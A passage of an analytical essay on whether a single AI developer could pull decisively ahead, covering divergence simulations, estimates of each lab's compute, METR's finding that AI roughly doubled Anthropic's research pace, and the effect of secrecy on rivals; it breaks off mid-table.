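Technology was self-reinforcing (λ₁ was positive) in 96 percent of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Of the 82 runs that got there without self-reinforcing technology, 80 depended on reinvestment in hardware and only two on the development flywheel alone, because growing deployment usually ran into hardware limits. Sytsma's online summary, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. A few runs took only three years. In most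 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, a takeoff of the length Kokotajlo had in mind would have ended well before then.

These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they shouldn't be read as probabilities. He drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62 percent of the draws were positive, and every run with a positive λ₁ was bound to diverge, however small the lead. For β and ρ, he had no evidence and used the full range from 0 to 1. He chose wide ranges to explore what could happen and says the results aren't forecasts.

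His results still allow a rough estimate of how much the choice of range matters. Of the 4,000 runs, about 2,500 should have had a positive λ₁ and 1,500 a negative one. About 78 percent of the positive group reached a 100-fold gap, compared with 5 percent of the negative group, and the gap closed in more than half of the negative group. Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology (a positive λ₁) a 30 percent chance would expect a 100-fold gap in about 27 percent of cases, and someone who gave it a 10 percent chance would expect one in about 13 percent. Across all the simulations, 51 percent of runs reached a 100-fold gap.

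The model also assumes that the follower closes the same fraction of the gap each year, no matter how far behind it is. Sytsma notes that followers might close a larger fraction as the gap grows, since there is more for them to copy. Fewer runs would then diverge, and in those that did, the gap would level off at a very large size instead of growing forever.

### What the follower could do about it

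Sytsma also tested policies the follower could use against the leader once the leader's income reached five times its own. Under denial, the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supply chains. Under containment, it tries to keep other countries from adopting the leader's AI, for example through technical standards and purchasing rules. The next table gives the share of runs in which each policy prevented a 100-fold gap.

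| Policy | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against a leader that depends on hardware and investment, because it weakens several parts of the loop at once. Against self-reinforcing technology, even strong denial usually delayed the outcome by only about a year, largely because the intervention was small. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by 0.06, so a leader that starts at 0.3 still has 0.24. Sytsma didn't test a policy that could cut λ₁ by 0.3, such as stealing the leader's models as fast as it trained them.

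He concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial succeeded about 25 percent of the time if the follower acted early. It fits the other runs less well, because strong denial worked about equally well at any of the earlier starting points, and going from weak to strong denial at a fivefold gap tripled the success rate.

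### From economic blocs to companies

Sytsma writes that the model could describe individual countries as well as blocs, but he doesn't apply it to companies. Each side in the model has an economy with its own savings and hardware. The United States and China fit this fairly well. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI computing power, not a few months' lead in research. On Sytsma's scale that is a hardware gap of 2.2, more than the strongest two-year head start in the simulations would add directly. The leading American companies share this advantage, so it doesn't put any of them ahead of the others.

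These companies also buy chips from the same suppliers and raise money from the same investors, which strengthens the hardware loop in some ways and weakens it in others. A company can spend a far larger part of its income on computing power than a country can, and when chips are scarce, each one it buys leaves fewer for its rival. But a rival with little income can still buy chips if investors expect it to catch up. It can also rent them in existing data centres, whereas Sytsma based the rate at which hardware gaps close on how long it takes to build chip factories and data centres.

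The learning term, β, is just as uncertain. *Data Sharing and Competition in Learning-by-Deploying Industries* (2026) models firms that improve their technology by using it. If they pool their data, they all learn from everyone's experience, so the largest firm has no learning advantage. The flywheel requires each firm to keep its data to itself and learn only from its own use. Firms that compete for customers have a reason to do this, especially while more data would still teach them a lot.

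Even separate data may not make the leader's models better. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) assumes that experience lowers the cost of adapting a model to a particular job but does not improve the underlying model. A business that has built its coding assistant around one company's models might then be reluctant to switch, while one with a more standard setup could switch easily. In Sytsma's terms, such experience would make a lead in deployment last longer without widening the lead in technology. If this were the only kind of experience, β would be zero and the development flywheel would stop.

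Diffusion is probably faster between companies than between blocs, because engineers can change jobs without changing countries. In Gan's model of three companies, none can get ahead if all publish their findings immediately. Real companies publish late and keep some research private, so they fall between immediate publication and complete secrecy. A company trying to catch up can't impose export controls on the leader, so it would need a government to carry out most of what Sytsma calls denial.

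A 100-fold gap in income also means much less between companies than between blocs. If one bloc had 100 times the income of the other, it would produce about 99 percent of their combined output. Anthropic already has 100 times the revenue of an AI company that takes in $650 million a year, but it is still a tiny part of the world economy.

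## How much AI compute each leading developer has

The models so far use mostly assumed numbers, but outsiders can at least estimate each company's computing power (compute). In May 2026, Epoch AI tentatively estimated that OpenAI had 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15 to 20 percent. In September, it published medians and 90 percent ranges for the five developers it considers the best resourced. The last two columns of the table are rough calculations from those medians, assuming a world total of 16 million H100-equivalents.

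| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% range | Share of the five | Share of the world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 28% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 26% | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 19% | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 16% | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 10% | 4% |

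No company had anywhere near 30 percent of the world's compute. OpenAI had close to 30 percent of the five developers' combined compute, and may have had more than that. If the other four were at their median estimates, OpenAI's share of the combined total would be between 22 and 33 percent, depending on where it fell in its own estimated range.

The ranking is also recent. Epoch AI's median estimates for the end of 2024 are 420,000 H100-equivalents for DeepMind, 386,000 for OpenAI and 209,000 for Anthropic. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so DeepMind may not have been ahead. In one year, OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold and Anthropic's 5.7-fold. Growth that fast can change the ranking within the first half of a takeoff that lasts several years.

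### From gigawatts to chips

OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres could draw 0.2 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into numbers of chips. An H100, including its share of the surrounding equipment, draws about 1,450 watts, so 1.9 gigawatts would run 1.3 million of them. Nvidia's newer GB200 draws about 2,100 watts but has the computing power of 2.5 H100s, so a fleet of only GB200s would amount to 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, which assumes that OpenAI added chips each year in the proportions Nvidia was selling them.

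If OpenAI's gigawatts include cooling and other overheads, the power-based estimate drops to just over 1 million H100-equivalents, though Epoch AI thinks this is unlikely. OpenAI also reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the going rental prices. That is close to the original power-based estimate, which is reassuring because the two methods have little in common.

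Anthropic's figure is less reliable because it starts from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. Anthropic reportedly spent only 42 percent as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. If its compute were in the same proportion, it would have about 730,000 H100-equivalents. But the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic had 470,000 by itself, and Anthropic rents many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total above a million seems more likely.

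All these figures also compare chips by their specifications. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) divides each chip's peak rate of simple 8-bit operations by the H100's, so a million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. They may deliver less than that on real workloads.

### Why Google's chips aren't all DeepMind's

Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, or roughly a quarter of the world total. Its AI laboratory, DeepMind, probably uses a third of Google's compute.

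Part of the difference comes from the delay between a chip's sale and its use. Epoch AI derived Google's total from chip sales and assumed that about 69 percent of those chips were running, which leaves 3.4 million. Google's finance chief has said that around half of its machine-learning compute serves the cloud business. Some of that half is rented to other companies, including DeepMind's competitor Anthropic, so it shouldn't all count as DeepMind's. But some of it runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI guessed that DeepMind accounts for 35 percent of the cloud half and 57 percent of the other half, which it shares with Google products such as advertising, translation and maps. That gives DeepMind 46 percent of Google's working chips, or 1.58 million.

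The estimate depends heavily on the two guesses, and DeepMind's true share of Google's compute could be anywhere from a third to two thirds. Even with every chip Google had running, DeepMind would have had about 21 percent of the world's working compute.

Meta's laboratory also shares compute with the rest of its company, though on a smaller scale. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and roughly half of that probably went to the systems that choose what people see on Facebook and Instagram. Most of SpaceXAI's chips are in two data centres in Memphis. In 2026, it agreed to rent one of them and part of the other to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. The deal transferred the use of some 300,000 H100-equivalents, about half of SpaceXAI's 2025 total, from the smallest of the five developers to one of the largest.

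### Ten percent or thirty?

Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

| What OpenAI's 1.74 million is a share of | OpenAI's share |
|---|---|
| All AI chips sold (20 million) | 9% |
| Working chips, if installation takes three months (16 million) | 11% |
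| Working chips, if installation takes six months (12 million) | 15% |
| The five developers' compute (6.1 million) | 28% |

Uncertainty about how many chips were installed affects a developer's share much less than whether that share is measured against the world's compute or the five developers' combined compute. To have 30 percent of 16 million H100-equivalents, OpenAI would have needed 4.8 million, almost three times what it had.

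With the six-month delay, the five developers' medians would add up to 51 percent of the world total. But a longer delay also means that Google and Meta had fewer chips running. Allowing for that lowers the combined share to about 47 percent, which is consistent with Epoch AI's view that the five probably had less than half.

Smaller developers train and run language models on some of the world's remaining compute, other companies run open models on it, and a good deal goes to image generation, biology and recommendation systems. Little of this looks like research that could give one company a decisive advantage, so OpenAI's share of the relevant research is probably higher than its 11 percent share of compute.

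### How long can the leaders' share keep rising?

The next table works through Epoch AI's earlier illustration, in which the top two companies start with 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. It also shows how everyone else's compute would have to change.

| Year | Pair's share of world compute | One company's share, if the two are equal | Pair's share of the compute added that year | Growth in everyone else's compute |
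|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 13% | 30% | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 36% | 18% | 40% | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 47% | 24% | 53% | 2.4 times |
| 4 | 63% | 32% | 71% | 2.1 times |
| 5 | 84% | 42% | 95% | 1.3 times |

The two companies each reach 30 percent only when their combined share reaches 60 percent. That takes almost four years, or until late 2029 if the first year is 2026. After two years each has 18 percent, the same share that Dean projected for the leading company in *AI 2027* by then.

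The first two rows look realistic. Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, told the podcaster Dwarkesh in August 2026 (*Dylan Patel*) that OpenAI and Anthropic were together taking about 30 percent of the compute added in 2026 and would take 40 to 50 percent in 2027 on contracts already signed. He expected each to pass 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026, up from about 2. (They would need to reach about 6.5 gigawatts each to account for 30 percent of the 30 gigawatts he expected the world to add.) Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public describes plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

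But the illustration breaks down in the sixth year, when the pair would have to take 126 percent of all new compute. Price would become a problem well before then. When Dwarkesh recorded the interview, compute cost $10 million to $15 million per megawatt a year, and at that price almost anyone could make money by running a free Chinese model on it. Dylan Patel thought that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to pay $25 million to $50 million per megawatt to get 70 percent of the supply. They might be able to afford that, since Anthropic's revenue had reached as much as $50 million per megawatt. But if safety concerns or regulators keep their best models off the market, their revenue will fall and they won't be able to offer as much. Google, Meta and Amazon may also prefer to keep their chips.

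Once the pair has most of the world's compute, its compute can grow only as fast as the world builds more. Epoch AI calculates that quadrupling would then require spending on chips and data centres to more than double every year, even as chips get better value. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $16 trillion in 2031, about a seventh of the world's current annual output.

World compute may be growing more slowly than the illustration assumes. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold over a year. If the leading pair could still quadruple its stock each year, it would reach 60 percent of world compute in about two and a half years instead of almost four, but it would also run out of chips to buy sooner.

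### Research or customers?

Using compute to answer customers' questions leads to few or no discoveries. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research, including training new models. In 2024, the share was closer to three quarters, or about $5 billion of a $6.8 billion cloud bill. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers in 2025, a split of 60 to 40.

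There is only indirect evidence of how much compute DeepMind has. Google's 2025 accounts show $16.8 billion for a category that is mostly shared AI research. OpenAI's research expenses were about $19 billion, but DeepMind's compute is cheaper because Google designs many of its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin. Epoch AI takes this as weak evidence that DeepMind had around a million H100-equivalents for research, slightly more than OpenAI.

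These figures allow a rough estimate of shares of research compute, which are closer to what Kokotajlo's conjecture is about than shares of all compute. If Meta and SpaceXAI also used half of their compute for research, the five developers had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents for research, of which DeepMind had 29 percent, OpenAI 26 percent and Anthropic 21 percent. The rest of the world had about 10 million for all purposes. If a tenth of that went to AI research, DeepMind had 23 percent of the world's research compute, and if three tenths did, it had 16 percent. Both estimates are well above DeepMind's 10 percent share of all compute but below 30 percent.

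A company can raise its share of research compute by using less of its own compute to serve customers. If OpenAI had put 70 percent of its compute into research while the others changed nothing, it would have had 33 percent of the five developers' research compute without buying more chips. Dylan Patel believes that companies have begun to make this shift. He described the usual split as 50 percent for research, 10 percent for training the models that companies release, and 40 percent for customers, and he expects the customers' portion to shrink. He points out that Anthropic kept adding more compute each month in 2026 while its monthly gains in revenue levelled off, and infers that the extra compute went to research. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because revenue gains would also level off if each customer's request needed more compute than before.

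### Where the researchers are

AI research appears less concentrated when measured by researchers instead of chips. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports an analysis by the data company Zeki of 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. Zeki didn't publish a headcount for each company, but a 30 percent share would be about 6,300 people. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* gives OpenAI's entire staff as roughly 4,500, with a plan to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026. OpenAI would therefore have fallen short of 6,300 even if every employee had been a researcher. Most of the new hires won't be researchers either. When Epoch AI counted open jobs, only 7 percent of OpenAI's and 12 percent of Anthropic's were in research, and sales was the largest category at both.

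According to Zeki, Anthropic's research staff has grown by 152 percent a year and OpenAI's by 97 percent, both from a small base, compared with 27 percent for DeepMind's. In the spring of 2023, DeepMind hired about twelve people for every one who left, but by the summer of 2026 it hired only about two. A quarter of the people who left DeepMind in the latest year went to Anthropic.

A company with spare compute can also add research labour without hiring, by running AI agents that do some of its researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI agents' work a day, at the prices customers pay. Over 250 working days that is more than $150,000, about what many companies pay an engineer. For the heaviest tenth of users, the figure was more than $7,000 a day.

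### Do ideas matter more than chips?

IAPS, an AI policy think tank, argues in *Compute is a Strategic Resource* that being short of compute is not an advantage overall. It is responding to people who think compute is a poor guide to research because the best ideas come from clever people, perhaps especially those who are short of chips. It quotes a similar argument by John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution, who wrote in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained a strong model cheaply, that American export controls were pushing Chinese companies to invent more efficient methods. IAPS agrees that they were, but argues that if a shortage helped overall, companies would be selling their chips, and universities, which have few, would be producing more of the new algorithms. OpenAI was instead spending nearly ten times as much on compute as on salaries.

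That reply shows that companies want compute, but they might want it only to train bigger models and serve more customers. How they use their research compute is stronger evidence. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compared the cost of training the models a company released with its total spending on research compute. The released models took about 10 percent of that spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12 percent at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, also Chinese. The rest went mostly to trying things out, such as testing ideas at small scale, generating training data and training models that were never released. These companies therefore spend several times as much compute on finding out which ideas work as on training the models they release.

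OpenAI's researchers evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. In August 2026, the company restricted work on Astra, its most capable model, for security reasons. In the training work OpenAI analysed, compute going to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent within a week, and other models used about 85 percent of the freed compute. OpenAI published nothing on whether the substitute experiments were as valuable.

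Companies that are catching up can come close to the leaders with much less compute. According to Dylan Patel, the leading Chinese laboratories apart from ByteDance have at most 100 to 200 megawatts each, a small fraction of what OpenAI has, and their models are not that far behind. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year, while OpenAI spent $5 billion. A follower can skip many experiments if it knows which ones succeeded elsewhere. But the conjecture is about who makes the discoveries, and a company that saves compute by copying makes fewer of them. Compute is therefore probably a better guide to a company's share of new ideas than to the quality of its models.

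Even then, discoveries should be spread more evenly than compute. If Gan's assumption about diminishing returns to research compute applied to the five developers, DeepMind, with 29 percent of their research compute, would make 25 percent of their discoveries, while SpaceXAI, with 9 percent, would make 14 percent. OpenAI would have needed twice its research compute to make 30 percent of the group's discoveries, assuming every company gets the same amount of research from each chip.

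## Unequal research speed-ups at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Two companies with the same number of chips won't make the same number of discoveries if AI speeds up research more at one than at the other. The best evidence of such a speed-up comes from an eleven-week study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR concluded in November 2026 that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also described their progress, but they measured different things.

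### What METR found at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees on the study from August 12 to October 29. It held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. One member of the team had been discussing a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

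According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models and relied on records and interviews instead. The records included the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, so METR could put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones.

METR's main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR estimated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 until then, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

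The interval understates the estimate's uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9, and Brinsa reports that METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in the rate of progress. Including newer, unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made a lasting change more plausible.

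When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR gives two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was and suggest that 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case their scores would be a poor guide to Anthropic's progress and 1.9 could still be right. Neither estimate shows how fast Anthropic's rivals are progressing, since the 1.4 comes from a combined trend that includes Anthropic's models.

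METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. If that is right, AI alone has multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.7. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but it thinks other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more of them with AI. AI could not yet contribute very significantly by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

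Most of the team settled on a speed-up of about two for well-specified tasks, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so even 1.3 would have been at the top of his range.

Anthropic considers AI to have dramatically accelerated progress if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. In an amended filing for its stock market listing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met this threshold based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

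### Google DeepMind and OpenAI measured other things

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the report showed that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

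The report came out in October. In late November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build its successors) a significant factor in the laboratory's latest gains and faster releases (Faridi, *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

The two statements don't necessarily conflict. If ideas get harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep improving its models at the same rate, and AI could be supplying that extra effort. AI would then be a major cause of the progress without speeding it up. Google DeepMind may also have sped up after it collected the data for its report, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant something broader by self-improvement. His remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but it is a reason not to treat October's finding as settled.

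OpenAI said in its September account that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Most of its evidence is about how much work researchers and their AI agents do. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that agents were doing three days of work for every day a human researcher worked. By November the ratio was almost six to one.

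OpenAI's researchers were also running more experiments. 龙's *OpenAI首度公布“内部RSI进展”*, a Chinese news report on the September account, says that the number of experiments per active experimenter in August was the highest since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. OpenAI warned that its compute had also grown considerably, so agents may not explain the whole increase. Deciding what to work on and whether to continue was still only a small part of the agents' work. OpenAI expected overall progress to speed up less than these measures of activity.

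| Company | What the evidence measures | Result | Who did the assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How fast capability scores rise, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | 1.9 times as fast | METR, using Anthropic's data |
| Google DeepMind | The trend in its own capability index | No significant speed-up | Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI | Agents' working time, code and experiments | About 3 agent workdays per human workday in August | OpenAI |

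Each result in the first two rows compares a company with its own past, so the results don't show that Anthropic does research twice as fast as Google DeepMind. If Anthropic had been progressing half as fast as Google DeepMind in 2024, doubling its pace would only have brought it level. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent acceleration look larger.

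Converting OpenAI's figures into a rate of progress requires knowing how much each extra experiment or agent workday contributes. Three times as many experiments might produce three times as many discoveries, or far fewer if researchers had already been running the most promising ones. In November, OpenAI added a capability index to its measurements, the "OpenAI ECI", which is closer to what the other two companies track. A proper comparison would still require the three companies to test their internal models on the same benchmarks and use the same starting date.

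Better benchmarks may also be hard to find. METR notes that Anthropic's are increasingly saturated, meaning that models already score close to the maximum. Another METR study, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

### Why doubling progress might take a tenfold speed-up in labour

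Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, argues that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers by much more than a factor of two. The argument in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the formula

effective compute = compute multipliers × training compute.

Effective compute stands for the overall capability of AI. A compute multiplier is an improvement in algorithms that has the same effect as more training compute. For example, an improvement that lets a company train an equally good model with half the compute is a multiplier of 2.

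The effects of algorithms and training compute multiply, so their growth rates add. Suppose each normally contributes one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. To double the total to four while training compute still contributes one, algorithms must contribute three, so algorithmic progress must become three times as fast. If algorithms normally contribute two thirds of progress instead of half, it must become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra gives a range of 2.5 to 3, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are uncertain.

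The next step concerns what it takes to improve algorithms. Cotra assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter about equally:

speed of algorithmic progress = constant × √(labour × experiment compute).

This is a simple Cobb-Douglas function. If experiment compute grows no faster than before, doubling research speed takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much.

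Finally, Cotra accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the human workforce grows at about its old rate, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months, AI must be making labour about ten times as productive, though the figure could be substantially higher or lower.

Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes outside the company. That is different from giving each researcher a team of ten, because ten people get in one another's way.

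The result is very sensitive to METR's estimate. The next table applies the first two steps to different speed-ups, assuming that algorithms normally provide half of progress and that AI causes all of the acceleration.

| Speed-up in overall progress | Speed-up in algorithmic progress | Speed-up in labour, before ideas get harder |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
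| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Weighting labour and compute equally is a simplifying assumption that also affects the result. If labour had a weight of 0.7 and compute 0.3, making algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast would take 3.7 times the labour. If the weights were reversed, it would take 21 times the labour.

A Cobb-Douglas function also assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of compute. If experiments instead took up a fixed half of every project, faster labour could at most double the speed of algorithmic progress, not triple it. Either experiments are less of a bottleneck than that, or something other than faster labour has contributed to Anthropic's acceleration.

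Cotra notes that the tenfold figure fits informal Slack polls in which Anthropic's employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The polls aren't strong support, because staff voted with emoji reactions and METR considered the results very loose evidence.

Thomas Kwa, also at METR, based his estimate on Anthropic's code output instead. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, and calculated that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive. He gives this as his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. Because his estimate is a minimum for an earlier period, it is consistent with Cotra's but only weakly supports it.

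Kokotajlo's conjecture is about a company's share of research, measured in discoveries, so the figure to use is how much faster the company makes discoveries, not how much faster its researchers work. In Cotra's calculation, a company whose researchers work ten times as fast improves its algorithms only two to three times as fast.

### What a speed-up does to research shares

Suppose Alder, Birch and Cedar are the only three firms doing AI research, and each makes 30 discoveries a year, a third of the total. If Alder doubles its pace to 60 while Birch and Cedar still make 30 each, the total rises from 90 to 120. Alder's share rises to half, and the other two firms' shares fall to a quarter each.

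In the basic hoarding model, with no leaks and returns to ideas of 1, a company that does half of the research can increase its lead over its rivals without limit. Doubling its research speed would be enough for Alder to reach that share, but only if the others didn't speed up too.

| Alder's speed-up | Alder's share if the other two don't speed up | Alder's share if they become 1.4 times as fast |
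|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 35% | 28% |
| 1.4 times | 41% | 33% |
| 2 times | 50% | 42% |
| 2.9 times | 59% | 51% |

The first and last rows use the lowest and highest results from METR's alternative analyses. The evidence is so uncertain that Alder's share could be far above half or below the third it started with.

Anthropic's position differs from Alder's because there are many more than three AI developers. The rough assumptions that gave Google DeepMind 16 to 23 percent of the world's research compute at the end of 2025 give Anthropic 11 to 16 percent. If Anthropic's share of discoveries matched its share of compute, and it then doubled its pace while everyone else stayed at theirs, it would now make 20 to 28 percent of discoveries. That is below Kokotajlo's 30 percent, even on the generous assumption that no other company has sped up, but the calculation leaves out the compute that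 Anthropic added in 2026.

A share gained this way may not last. If Birch and Cedar also double their pace six months after Alder, each company's share returns to a third. In those six months, Alder makes 30 discoveries and the others make 15 each. If nobody shares anything, Alder then leads each of them by 15 discoveries, or three months of work at their new pace.

If Alder continues to accelerate and doubles its pace again before the others respond, its share would rise to two thirds. Cotra thinks Anthropic's speed-up could compound in this way, and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Even if the acceleration compounds,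 Anthropic's share will grow only if its rivals' research accelerates less.

### From benchmark scores to strategically relevant research

All of these calculations assume that a faster rise in capability scores means more discoveries, but METR's evidence doesn't establish that. The AECI combines results on tasks with clear answers, and METR considers the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. A model might get much better at running a well-defined experiment without getting better at choosing which experiment to run.

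A company's models can also improve because of discoveries made elsewhere. If Cedar copied every useful idea from Alder and Birch, its scores would rise quickly, but its share of research would be zero. Anthropic presumably uses published research, and new employees bring ideas with them, so some of the progress in its scores comes from other people's work. METR measured how fast the models improved, not how many of the improvements originated at Anthropic.

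Benchmark scores also don't show which discoveries matter strategically. An advance that makes a model cheaper to train may help a company more in a contest for power than one that raises the model's math scores. Benchmark scores leave out research on chips and weapons, too.

### Anthropic's redactions as a case of hoarding

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's published assessment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company's stated aim was to withhold confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers".

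This is hoarding in the sense of Kokotajlo's model. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some of this is data about research rather than a method a rival could copy. But a rival that knew which bottlenecks mattered, or how much progress a line of research had produced, could avoid many unsuccessful experiments.

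Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to Brinsa, he defended them by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to speed up. Anthropic may also have had a safety motive, since its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the industry to slow down. The motive doesn't affect the hoarding model, because rivals lack the information either way.

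In Kokotajlo's 2019 scenario, the leading companies become secretive early in the takeoff. Anthropic has been much more open, since it sells its models and let METR publish the conclusion that its progress had roughly doubled, but it kept the explanation private. This resembles Wei Dai's search engine model, in which a company sells the service and hides how it works.

Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to tell when a company is pulling ahead. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that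 Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold by mid-July. The public learned this almost four months later.

The redactions are good evidence that a leading company withholds information about its research, but they don't show how valuable that information is. Anthropic's rivals may already have discovered some of it themselves. They could also learn it by hiring Anthropic's researchers, many of whom presumably know what the redacted passages contain.

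## How fast a leader's advances reach its rivals

In the hoarding model, a company with 30 percent of the research gains much less from its share if its secrets leak quickly. The model treats all leaks alike, but they differ in what they give a rival. Hiring an engineer may give it a method it can build on, copying a file may give it a finished capability it can use at once, and hearing that an experiment worked may tell it only that something is possible.

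| Route | What the rival gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | A method | Compute to use the method |
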